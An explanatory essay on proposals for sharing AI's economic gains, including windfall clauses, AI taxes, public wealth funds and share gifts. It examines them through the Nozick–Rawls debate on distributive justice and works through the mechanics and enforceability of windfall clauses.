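# Windfall clauses, AI taxes and public ownership of AI: can they share the gains fairly?

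## Who gains from AI by default, and what has been proposed

Windfall clauses, AI taxes and public ownership of AI firms are proposals for sharing the income from artificial intelligence (AI). A windfall clause is a commitment by an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. An AI tax takes part of what the firms and their owners earn, or charges for the use of AI, and the government can then pay the money out to everyone. Public ownership means that citizens hold shares in the firms, either in their own names or through a state-run fund. Supporters of these ideas disagree about a great deal, but they share the worry that advanced AI may make the world much richer while most of the money goes to a small number of owners.

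O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) accept in *The Windfall Clause* that technology has improved most people's lives over the long run, but add that the wealth from factory machinery, steam power and railways went at first to a few countries and individuals. How far AI follows the same path depends on how its gains reach people, whether through wages, prices, profits or share values.

### How the gains reach people

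Most people live on wages, so wages are the most important way for gains from AI to reach them. An employee with better tools produces more, and firms that compete for such employees usually have to pay them more. The benefit stops when the machine can do the whole job. A translator who corrects AI drafts may get through five times as much text and earn more for it, but once clients accept the drafts uncorrected, they have no reason to hire her. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that when it is below one, people and machines complement each other, and wages rise even as automation spreads. When it is above one, firms can easily switch to machines, and the share of income that goes to wages falls.

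Nobody yet knows on which side of that line AI will end up. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, writes in its *Economic Policy Framework* that US evidence already suggests weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen roughly 20% from its 2024 peak. That fall is consistent with AI replacing workers, but firms also stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, still describe AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

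Lower prices help people who neither work with AI nor own any of it. Someone who gets a contract checked or a rash explained for next to nothing has gained, whatever happens to her pay. This gain will probably shrink. Growiec and colleagues think the AI industry is deliberately keeping prices low to grow quickly, and some firms' accounts fit that view. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projected in internal documents that it would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion. Much of that money goes on training new models, but investors have in effect been covering part of users' bills. When they want their money back, only competition will hold prices down. Cheap AI also does little to lower the price of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as land in a city.

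Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use, such as profit beyond what investors need in order to put up the money. It can come from a monopoly or a scarce asset. There are good reasons to expect rents in AI. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, which favours firms that are already large. Software also copies almost instantly onto available hardware, so the best system can quickly take most of a market. O'Keefe and colleagues add a reason specific to machine learning. If a model can apply what it learned in one field to another, a company gains by working in many fields.

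If AI skills prove hard to transfer between fields, there might be a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one dominant company overall. Models that learn from less data would weaken the advantage of holding a lot of it. The companies that build the models may also not be the ones that collect the rents. In Growiec and colleagues' economic model, the scarce resource in the long run is the physical equipment on which AI runs, so the money goes to whoever owns the chips, data centres and robots.

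Share values are the fastest route for the gains from AI, and a few terms help explain them. Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A dividend is a payment a company makes to its shareholders, usually out of profit. A voting share gives its holder a say in the company's decisions, above all in electing the directors who oversee it. A public benefit corporation is a company legally required to pursue a social good as well as profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*.

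The people who control an AI company need not be the people who profit from it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five members with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Conversely, a citizen could receive dividends from an AI company and have no influence on what it does.

A share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so shareholders can become rich years before the profits arrive. This has already happened on a large scale. According to the British magazine Prospect, seven US technology companies investing heavily in AI made up just over a fifth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, in 2022, and now make up about a third. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) valued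 a 5% holding at around $54 billion in late November, which implies over $1 trillion for the whole company. Prices can fall again. Prospect points to deals in which the chipmaker Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and doubts that anyone can tell from such deals how much of the boom is real. But if the expectations are right, today's shareholders have already collected a good part of the gain, and a worker who buys shares next year will pay a price that includes it.

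### Why a falling labour share matters

Economists divide a country's income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines, software and companies. The split matters because total income can grow while most people become poorer. Suppose ten people each earn the same wage, and one of them also owns all the machines. Total income is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so each person earns 6 in wages, and the owner receives 46 in total. AI then doubles total income to 200, while the labour share drops to 20%. Wages now add up to 40, or 4 each. Nine people have a third less income than before, while the owner's income has risen to 164.

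Workers can gain in absolute terms even when labour's share of income falls, provided growth outruns the fall. In the same example, if AI had multiplied income by five, wages would add up to 100, and each worker would have 10 instead of 6. Income would have to triple for workers to break even. The gap between the owner and the workers widens regardless, because with a labour share of 20% the owner takes 82% of all income, however large the total.

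Real ownership is less lopsided than one person in ten holding everything, but Growiec and colleagues explain why moving income from work to capital still tends to raise inequality. Each person has only one brain, but people can accumulate capital without any such limit and leave it to their children. In the US the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for listed shares. Growiec and colleagues measure overall inequality by weighting the inequality in each source of income (human work, physical capital, AI) by the square of that source's share of total income, then adding terms for the overlap between sources. The overlap raises inequality because people with valuable skills tend to own more capital too. Overall inequality can therefore rise without anyone's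 holdings becoming more unequal, if income moves from human work, which is spread widely, to physical capital and AI, which are not.

How far it moves depends on what AI becomes. If AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, then in their model the labour share settles at a stable level, and the share that goes to AI itself shrinks towards zero because AI becomes so plentiful. Under what they call transformative AI, meaning systems that do every economically valuable task better than people, human thinking is replaceable. Machines and computing power become the bottleneck, and their owners' share of income climbs towards 100%.

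This is a framework for sorting policies, and Growiec and colleagues do not present it as a forecast. It leaves out how people would save or how markets would respond, and it assumes that ownership stays as concentrated as it is now, though most proposals for sharing the gains aim to change that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of the same scenario, an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Prospect puts the total earnings of US workers in 2024 at almost $12 trillion, so a shift of one tenth of that from workers to owners would come to about $1.2 trillion a year.

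Governments already use taxes and public spending to soften shifts of income from wages to profits, so the default is never what markets alone would produce. But Anthropic notes that effective tax rates in the US are much higher on labour than on capital. As income shifts to profits, the state therefore collects a smaller share of it, just as more people need support.

When a country rents its AI from foreign companies, the profits go abroad, and no domestic tax on local shareholders will reach them. Poorer countries could also lose the advantage of cheap labour, which many have relied on to industrialise and which O'Keefe and colleagues expect automation to erode.

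### The proposals so far

The idea of sharing AI profits is more than a decade old, but until 2026 few people outside a small circle of researchers discussed it. The main steps are these:

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* that AI firms promise to share any profits above a very high ceiling. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall clause*, an online reference entry, he was the first to propose such a clause.
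- January 2020: O'Keefe and colleagues developed the suggestion into a binding contract, with the main payments due only if a firm's yearly profits reach something like 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.
- April 2026: OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens.
- June 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, as set out in Sen. Bernie Sanders’s office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.
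- June 2026: President Trump told reporters that the US government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
- June 2026: Anthropic called for investment accounts for all working-age Americans, which shares in AI companies could help to fund.
- July 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.
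- October 2026: Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a fund of its own, subject to stockholder approval, with more to follow at the board's discretion if the company's value rises far enough.
- November 2026: Musk pledged two shares in SpaceX, the space and AI company he runs, to every child in the US, a gift worth nearly $18 billion.

The plans that depend on Congress have moved slowly. The Sanders bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies without waiting for a law. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, and most of the money went into the chipmaker Intel. Gifts of shares need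 no legislation, but the giver decides who benefits and on what terms.

Some of these plans would move some of the gains after the market has distributed them, such as a tax on capital gains that pays for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Others would change who receives the gains to begin with, such as giving everyone an account full of shares now. Anthropic's framework includes both. It puts the accounts first, while unemployment is still around 5%, because they need years to grow and will do little for someone who loses her job next spring. It treats basic income and new taxes on AI as options to study in case unemployment passes all historical peaks. A windfall clause falls between the two types, since the firm makes its promise early and pays only once it has become enormously rich.

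The choice is partly practical, but it also depends on whether people think a fair society should correct the distribution afterward or set rules under which it needs less correcting.

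## Justice as a pattern of holdings or as fair institutions

Two American philosophers disagreed about that choice in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended a society whose basic rules work to the benefit of its poorest members. Robert Nozick, his colleague at Harvard, responded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by defending a state that only protects people against violence, theft and fraud. Nozick's book is still one of those most often assigned to students of political philosophy, according to Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024), an essay on the case against it. Anyone who says that an AI founder has earned his billions, or that nobody could earn that much, is taking a position in this dispute.

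### Nozick's three kinds of principle

Nozick disliked the phrase "distributive justice" because it suggests that somebody hands things out. He argued that nobody does this in a free society, where people get what they have from one another by exchange or as gifts. In his view, the overall result is no more a distribution than the marriages that result when people choose their own spouses. He preferred to talk about people's "holdings", and he sorted theories of justice by the facts they use to judge whether holdings are just.

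Under an end-state principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on the sizes of people's shares. If Ann has ten and Ben has five, and they swap, the new distribution is exactly as just as the old one. A utilitarian who always prefers the distribution with the greatest total happiness holds an end-state principle. Nozick thought that most people reject such principles once they consider cases. Nobody judges whether a murderer's small share is fair without asking why he is in prison. A socialist who believes that workers have earned the product of their labour would object if the owners received it, even if the range of incomes were right.

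Under a historical principle, people's past actions can give them different claims now. Nozick's entitlement theory is historical, and it has a rule for acquisition (how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned, provided, roughly, that others end up no worse off), a rule for transfer (sale and gift, but not theft or fraud) and a rule for correcting past violations of the other two. A person is entitled to a holding if she acquired it properly, or received it properly from someone who was entitled to it. Nozick argued that just steps from a just situation lead to a just situation, as valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion. But the steps must actually have happened. A thief's victims could have given him their goods, but they did not, so the goods are not his.

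A patterned principle requires holdings to vary with some feature of people, such as need, effort or merit. Nozick observed that almost every theory of justice is an attempt to fill in the blank in "to each according to his ...", which leads to a pattern. Some patterned principles are also historical, such as distribution by merit, which depends on what a person has done. Nozick's entitlement theory is historical but has no pattern. Under it, some people get their money from work and others from bets, gifts, inheritances or investments, so no single feature explains who has what.

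| Principle | Does the past matter? | Must holdings fit a pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | No | Yes |
| To each according to IQ | No | Yes |
| To each according to moral merit | Yes | Yes |
| Entitlement theory | Yes | No |

Nozick admitted that his entitlement theory has a large gap, because he never worked out the details of its three rules. The gap matters for AI fortunes because much of an AI company's value lies in software and in models that it trained on other people's writing. Nozick mentioned in passing that libertarians disagree about whether copyright and patents are legitimate at all, so nobody can use the theory to approve or condemn that value before settling what a person may own.

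### The Chamberlain example

Nozick's best-known argument does not depend on filling that gap. He asked readers to imagine a society that has adopted whatever distribution they think most just, perhaps equal shares, and called it D1. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every home ticket. Fans drop the money into a separate box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick called the new distribution D2.

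Nozick asked what could be unjust about D2. Everyone was entitled to their money under D1, and each fan chose to spend a quarter on Chamberlain when she could have bought a candy bar. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. They had no claim on the fans' quarters while the fans held them, so it is hard to see how they acquired one when the fans paid Chamberlain.

Suppose D1 gave everyone $10,000. A fan who went to one game now has $9,999.75, and Chamberlain has $260,000, or 26 times as much. To keep shares equal, the state must either stop fans from paying him or take the money away afterwards, and it must do so again next season. Nozick argued that the same thing would happen in a socialist economy if people could do as they liked with their own belongings after work. Somebody would melt down a few possessions, build a machine and pay others to run it. A socialist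 society would have to forbid such "capitalist acts between consenting adults" to prevent this.

Nozick's argument shows that nobody can hold society to a strict pattern at every moment while also letting people spend their shares freely. He conceded that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange, and he only conjectured that any pattern is either unstable or already satisfied by the entitlement system. He also left open whether some unplanned process could restore a pattern of holdings without anybody interfering.

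Nozick's Chamberlain example shows less about taxation, because he assumed that under D1, the starting distribution, people own their shares outright and whoever receives money from them may keep all of it. If D1 had included a public rule taxing income like Chamberlain's at 40%, the fans would have bought the same tickets, Chamberlain would have been entitled to $150,000, and nobody would have undone anyone's choice. Nozick partly acknowledged this in a footnote. He wrote that someone who believes in fair procedures might accept what he says about Chamberlain, provided that background institutions (the standing rules of property, tax, education and so on) keep certain conditions in place. He added that anyone who wants such institutions must justify them, since his own argument assumes nothing beyond a minimal state.

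Some critics reply that the pattern need not hold at every moment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) describes a version in which Chamberlain's extra money returns to others over time, so that people are equal over their whole lives though not on the day after the season ends. Nozick anticipated something like this reply and asked why, if others may take the money back eventually, Chamberlain should be allowed to keep it at all. A good answer is that people can plan around a rule that applies to an estate when its owner dies, but not around confiscation that could come at any moment.

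Nozick also objected to taking the money afterwards. He put taxes on earnings from work on a par with forced labour, because taking what someone earns in five hours is like making him work five hours for another person's purposes. He found it strange that the state may seize the goods of someone who prefers to keep working but not the free time of someone who prefers to stop early. This argument is most persuasive for wages. A shareholder whose stake in an AI company doubles in value has given up no hours for that gain, so the objection to taxing it has to rest mainly on her right to the shares themselves.

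### Cohen's reply

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, disputes Nozick's claim that the people who stayed at home lose nothing. He argues that what a person can do with her share depends on what others have as well as on what she has. When everyone in a town has $10,000, anyone can bid for the house by the river. Once one man has $260,000, he can outbid everyone else for it, so the others can buy less than before even though they still have $10,000 each.

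Large holdings also bring power over other people, and for Cohen this was a main reason to limit them. A fan buying a ticket to a basketball game probably isn't considering whether she wants to live alongside someone far richer than everyone else, and her children, who will also live with the result, bought no tickets. She might still want to see the game but prefer a rule under which no player can grow so rich from it. Cohen argued that a limit on holdings can protect the freedom of people who would otherwise depend on the rich, hence his subtitle, *how patterns preserve liberty*.

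This argument supports some limit but does not establish where it should be. It seems a little fanciful in Nozick's example, since a basketball player with $250,000 poses little threat to anyone, but less so for the owners of a company worth over $1 trillion.

*What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) defends Nozick against two objections, that Chamberlain must compensate society and that the distribution behind his income is morally arbitrary. It concludes that both fail and that no rationale for redistribution is left. But someone can accept that Chamberlain deserves his talent and owes nobody for it, and still object to what an untaxed fortune does to other people over the next thirty years.

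### Rawls on background justice

Rawls built much of his theory around that last worry. He distinguished allocative justice from distributive justice. Allocative justice concerns how to divide a given stock of goods among people whose needs are known and who did nothing to produce it, as when an aid agency shares out food after a flood. Distributive justice, in his sense, concerns fair rules for people who produce goods together over many years. He thought that justice in a society was distributive. Nozick accused his opponents of treating wealth as if it fell from heaven like manna, but Rawls also rejected that picture.

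Rawls wanted a case of what he called pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is fair because a fair procedure produced it, and there is no separate test of the outcome. His example was gambling. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each of them ends up with is fair. Dividing a cake is different, because everyone knows beforehand that equal slices are the right result.

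Nozick also thought that whatever comes out of a fair process is fair. Rawls thought the process Nozick described would not stay fair, and explained why in "The Basic Structure as Subject", which he presented in 1977 and later expanded, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers. By the basic structure he meant a society's main institutions and how they fit together, including the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family.

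On Nozick's view, if everyone's holdings are just to begin with, and everyone keeps their contracts and respects other people's property, then every later situation is also just. Rawls replied that the accumulated results of many separate deals, each of which seems fair, are likely to destroy the conditions that make deals fair. Suppose Chamberlain has collected $5 million after twenty seasons, and his children inherit it without having played a game. They can pay for the best schools, buy the local newspaper and fund a candidate for mayor. If a fan's daughter applies for a job at the only large firm in town, which they now own, she will sign whatever contract they offer because she is in a weak position to refuse, even though nobody has broken a rule.

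No single transaction is to blame, so a law about single transactions, such as a ban on fraud, cannot prevent this. Individuals cannot prevent it either, because they cannot know how their own purchases will add up with everyone else's. Rawls therefore wanted two sets of rules. Simple rules, such as those of contract, would govern people's dealings with one another. Separate laws on inheritance, taxation and education would keep wealth from becoming so concentrated that it ruins equal opportunity or lets the rich dominate politics. With those laws in place, people could pursue their own aims without considering how each deal affects society.

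Rawls also used an example from basketball. In the American professional league, the weakest teams get the first choice of new players and the champions choose last. This rule keeps the teams evenly matched, so that next season's games are worth playing, without cancelling anybody's victories. Every team knows the rule before the season starts.

Rawls and Nozick agree that a fair procedure makes a fair outcome, but disagree about whether the procedure needs regular correction to stay fair. The answer depends partly on facts. Rawls said that unregulated deals were "likely" to undermine fair conditions, but he relied on common sense rather than measurements. Nozick thought that a minimal state would protect politics from the rich better than a larger one, because it would have fewer favours to sell. That is a serious reply about politics, but it doesn't address the case of the daughter looking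 for a job.

### The difference principle, and whether it is a pattern

Rawls proposed two principles for judging the basic structure. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second allows inequalities only if they go with positions that everyone has a fair chance of reaching, whatever class they come from, and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. It ranks below the others, so a society may not give up the vote or equal opportunity to make the poor richer.

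An example that Rawls took from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how it works. It compares three possible constitutions for India in 1800, with numbers for how well each group could expect to do over a lifetime. The numbers measure what Rawls called primary goods, things such as income, wealth and opportunities that people need whatever else they want.

| Constitution | Indians | British | Worse-off group |
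|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 | 115 |

Under the difference principle, society should choose the third constitution because it has the highest number in the last column, even though it is also the most unequal. If a fourth constitution gave the Indians 105 and the British 200, the total would rise from 255 to 305, but Rawls would still prefer the third because the principle does not aim to raise the total.

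Parfit pointed out that the Indians, the worse-off group under the third constitution, would do better under the second. Rawls answered that the principle concerns positions in society, not named groups, and that the worst-off position under the third constitution is better than the worst-off position under the second. He also thought the example unrealistic, because with equal liberties and opportunities both groups would have members among the rich and the poor.

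Rawls set no limit on how far the top may rise above the bottom. He expected the gap to stay modest, because in a society with good schools for everyone many trained people would compete for the best-paid jobs and bring the pay down. That expectation suits an economy in which high incomes come from scarce skills. If most income goes to the owners of chips and data centres, competition among trained people will not bring those incomes down. The difference principle would then allow an enormous gap, as long as the poorest gained something from it that they could not get in another way. Any limit would have to come from the liberties and opportunities that Rawls ranked above that principle.

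Nozick charged that the principle is an end-state principle, and that Rawls's method could not have produced any other sort. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or history. Nozick compared them to students who have taken an exam but not seen their marks, and who must agree on how to share out the total. They might choose equal marks or, if unequal marks somehow raised the total, make the lowest mark as high as possible. They would have no self-interested reason to prefer the marks the examiner gave to the reverse, in which the best paper gets the worst mark. Nozick concluded that Rawls's method produced no historical principle because it left out everything people did to earn their holdings.

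Nozick also objected that parents do not spend everything they have on their least talented child and hold the others back until that child has gained as much as possible. If the difference principle is wrong for a family, he asked, what makes it right for a whole society? Rawls answered that people do not choose the basic structure they are born into, and that it shapes their chances, and even their ambitions, from the beginning. This answer is reasonable, but a child does not choose her family either, and Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure.

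Rawls's main reply was that Nozick had misdescribed the principle, which governs public rules and never single transactions. The government sets a tax in advance, and Chamberlain and his fans know about it when they make their plans. Nobody inspects or reverses their deal, and Rawls thought this interfered no more than any familiar tax does. Whatever people earn under the rules is theirs, with no further check on who ended up with what.

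This answers the charge only in part. Officials would not be constantly undoing people's choices, but anyone checking whether a tax code satisfies the difference principle still has to estimate how the poorest will do under it and under the alternatives, which is a judgement about results. Rawls in effect used an end-state test to choose the rules and then let the rules decide what each person may keep. Nozick would have objected anyway, because he counted periodic taxation as interference too.

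Nozick and Rawls ultimately disagree about where property comes from. For Nozick, things come into the world already owned, because somebody made them. For Rawls, a person has no claim to a particular income apart from the public rules under which she earned it. In *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, the legal scholars Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022) draw out what Rawls's view implies for private law. Scholars used to read Rawls as if his principles covered taxes and benefits but not contract and property law, and many economists still prefer to leave fairness to the tax system because income tax redistributes more efficiently. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana object that this takes existing property rights for granted, although the law creates them and they strongly affect who is rich. On their reading, lawmakers who follow Rawls would have to apply his principles to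 copyright terms and company law as well as to taxes.

### Property-owning democracy

Many readers thought Rawls was defending the welfare state, and he later blamed himself for not making clear that he was not. He asked which of five kinds of economy would satisfy his principles if it worked as intended, and concluded that pure free-market capitalism, central planning under a one-party state and welfare-state capitalism would not.

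A welfare state may provide medical care, unemployment pay and a decent minimum income and still leave nearly all productive property with a small class. That class then controls the economy and, indirectly, a good deal of politics, so citizens do not have a roughly equal chance of influencing the government. Rawls also objected that a welfare state waits until the end of each period to send money to those who have done badly. He feared that this would produce a discouraged underclass that depends on payments and takes no part in public life.

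Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, whose institutions spread capital, education and skills widely at the beginning of each period, so that most people enter the market with some of their own. Those who end up with least have still done their full share as partners, so what they receive is owed to them rather than given out of pity. This demands more than a monthly payment funded by a tax on AI profits, which would leave shares in AI companies with the people who already own them.

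Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from the British economist James Meade, who used it as a chapter title in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). Meade worried that automation would send nearly all income to the owners of machines, and he thought this was a good reason to spread ownership. Rawls added laws on inheritance and bequests, taxes to prevent excessive concentrations of wealth, and equal education. He thought liberal socialism, in which workers might elect the managers of firms that compete in ordinary markets, was equally compatible with his principles, and he left each country to choose between the two according to its history.

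Nozick's question applies here too, since keeping ownership widely spread sounds like keeping a pattern. But the pattern is loose, because Rawls wanted property shared evenly enough to protect political equality and fair opportunity, and many different distributions could meet that standard.

The proposal is weaker on practical questions. Rawls outlined his policies without trying to show that they would work, and he set aside whether people would comply with them and whether officials could run them. National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* calls his account of American capitalism almost completely false and his view of the alternatives remarkably optimistic, though it is favorable to his general framework. But Rawls was at least not far wrong about who owns productive assets, given how unequally Americans hold listed shares.

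### AI as part of the basic structure

Rawls hardly discussed technology, mentioning it only three times in *A Theory of Justice*. Gabriel (2022), a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that this omission is important. He describes the basic structure as a set of systems in which people and technology work together. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare offices to decide who qualifies for support, and banks to decide who gets a loan. These systems change the institutions they become part of. A lender that labels a customer a risk and charges her more makes her more likely to default.

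Rawls gave two reasons for applying principles of justice to an institution: it influences how individual choices add up over time, and so whether background conditions stay fair, and it profoundly affects people's chances in life. Gabriel thinks both reasons now apply to AI systems. The people who build and use these systems must therefore be able to justify them to the public in terms that citizens with different beliefs could accept, and a company's private goals are not enough.

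The most demanding part of Gabriel's argument is his use of the difference principle. He holds that an AI system in a central economic role should make the worst-off people as well off as they could be under any alternative design, a much higher standard than leaving them slightly better off than before. Gabriel denies that a society can meet this standard by letting companies build what they like and redistributing the money later. Some harms happen when the system makes its decisions, and a payment does not repair them, especially the harm to the self-respect of someone a machine has turned away.

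Gabriel admits that the argument is preliminary. Treating individuals consistently may conflict with giving different groups similar results, and he does not settle how far the principles apply beyond systems in major public and economic institutions. A designer would have trouble applying the difference principle to a single product, because Rawls meant it for institutions taken together. A loan algorithm that disadvantages poor applicants might do no harm if a public bank lends to them generously.

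Nearly all of Gabriel's examples concern how AI systems treat people, and he says little about who owns the companies that make them. But Rawls had already counted legally recognised forms of property, which include shares in an AI company, as part of the basic structure, so ownership can be included without Gabriel's argument.

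## Promises by firms: the windfall clause and its successors

Under a windfall clause, AI companies keep their current owners and promise to give away only part of their future profits. Nozick's theory would allow this, since it lets owners give away whatever they like. Rawls would have found it inadequate, because he wanted public rules that bind everyone, and a company can decline to sign the clause. Much therefore depends on why a firm would sign, how much it would actually pay and who could enforce payment.

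### The case for signing early

A company that doesn't know whether it will ever earn a trillion dollars a year gives up little by promising part of it. Once the company earns that much, the same promise costs hundreds of billions, and the shareholders will fight it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want firms to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. They also expect negotiations to be calmer before some people have become much richer and others resentful. Firms in this position are a little like the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, though they know far more about their own chances.

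O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what the windfall clause would cost a firm that signs it. They imagine a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and that would then owe about $488 billion every year forever. Money that far off is worth much less today, so they discount it at 10% a year and arrive at an expected cost of about $650 million in 2010 dollars. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year. The $650 million estimate is somewhat low because they took a tenth off the value for each year of waiting, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1. The usual method gives a cost of roughly $1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

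If the firm instead has a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years' time, the same yearly payment makes the promise cost it something like $200 billion today. A company whose investors are paying for a windfall cannot treat that windfall as a remote possibility. Signing was nearly free for an AI laboratory in 2019, but it probably isn't for the leading companies in 2026.

The other two advantages have held up better. A company can sign a windfall clause without any new law. The clause can also help people whom a tax would not. A tax on an American AI company mainly benefits Americans, while the clause could pay a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to that company's product.

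Companies might also sign out of self-interest. O'Keefe and colleagues mention goodwill among customers, and they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. That matters in an industry that competes fiercely for researchers. Signing might also reduce the risk that a government will tax the company heavily or seize it, especially abroad, where the host country could expect a share of the money.

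This last benefit to the firm could harm everyone else. If lawmakers drop a tax that would have raised money next year because a firm has promised a share of profits that may never come, the public has made a bad trade. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation may be better overall, and they say the clause leaves room for it. A firm could sign on the condition that its clause payments fall if they and its taxes together exceed some reasonable limit.

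### What a firm would owe

The windfall function sets a firm's payment based on its yearly profit before income tax, measured as a share of gross world product. It works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates below as an illustration and expected a final version to differ. The dollar amounts assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round number close to its present level.

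| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars today | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% on the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% on the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total would be about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. A firm that earned $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, less than 1%, and one that earned $5 trillion would owe about $771 billion, or 15%.

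Because the brackets rise with the world economy, a firm owes less on a given profit as the world grows richer. In the 2060 example, the same $5 trillion profit is a smaller share of a $268 trillion economy, so the firm owes $488 billion.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who would rather spread ownership in advance, object that a firm in their scenario would give away less than 2% of its profits. Under the clause's brackets, this is true of any profit below about 1.06% of gross world product, or $1.27 trillion today. No company had ever earned that much when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Above that level the objection soon fails, because the average rate passes 8% by $2 trillion, but it is fair for every existing company. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits that reached even the 1% bracket, and Apple's were about 0.06% of gross world product.

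Anthropic is further from having to pay. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its profit is about $7 billion a year, which would have to grow sixteenfold before Anthropic owed anything.

The rates at the bottom are deliberately low, partly because O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a signatory with heavy obligations would lose to rivals that had signed nothing. One percent is roughly what a typical large American company gives to charity. Twenty percent is just under the American corporate tax rate, so a firm with a windfall would in effect pay a second corporate tax. The total rises smoothly, so earning another dollar never leaves a firm poorer.

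### Making the promise hold

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an American company may promise to give away a fifth of its future profits, even though they must act in its best interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer heavily to managers, and they have accepted charitable gifts on the theory that giving benefits the company. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it.

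Stock options work in the same way. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. Facebook had been worth $100 million earlier in 2005, so paying him that much then would have been ridiculous, but the options were cheap when granted and nobody could know what they would be worth.

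The comparison works less well for a company that already expects to be rich, because its directors would be promising something valuable and a shareholder who sued them would have a better case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. This legal form helps the leading AI companies here, because it gives their directors more room to be generous.

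Enforcement is harder because American courts do not usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. Somebody outside the company therefore needs a contract with it, and O'Keefe and colleagues give that role to the distributors, the organisations that would receive and spend the money. The token payments in the 1% bracket also help with enforcement, because a firm that has paid for several years will struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. They also give the distributor practice while the sums are small.

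None of this would necessarily stop a company that decided to break its word. A firm earning several percent of world output would be hard to beat in court, and it might find it easier to lobby for a law that voids the contract than to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a clause alone probably cannot deal with deliberate defiance.

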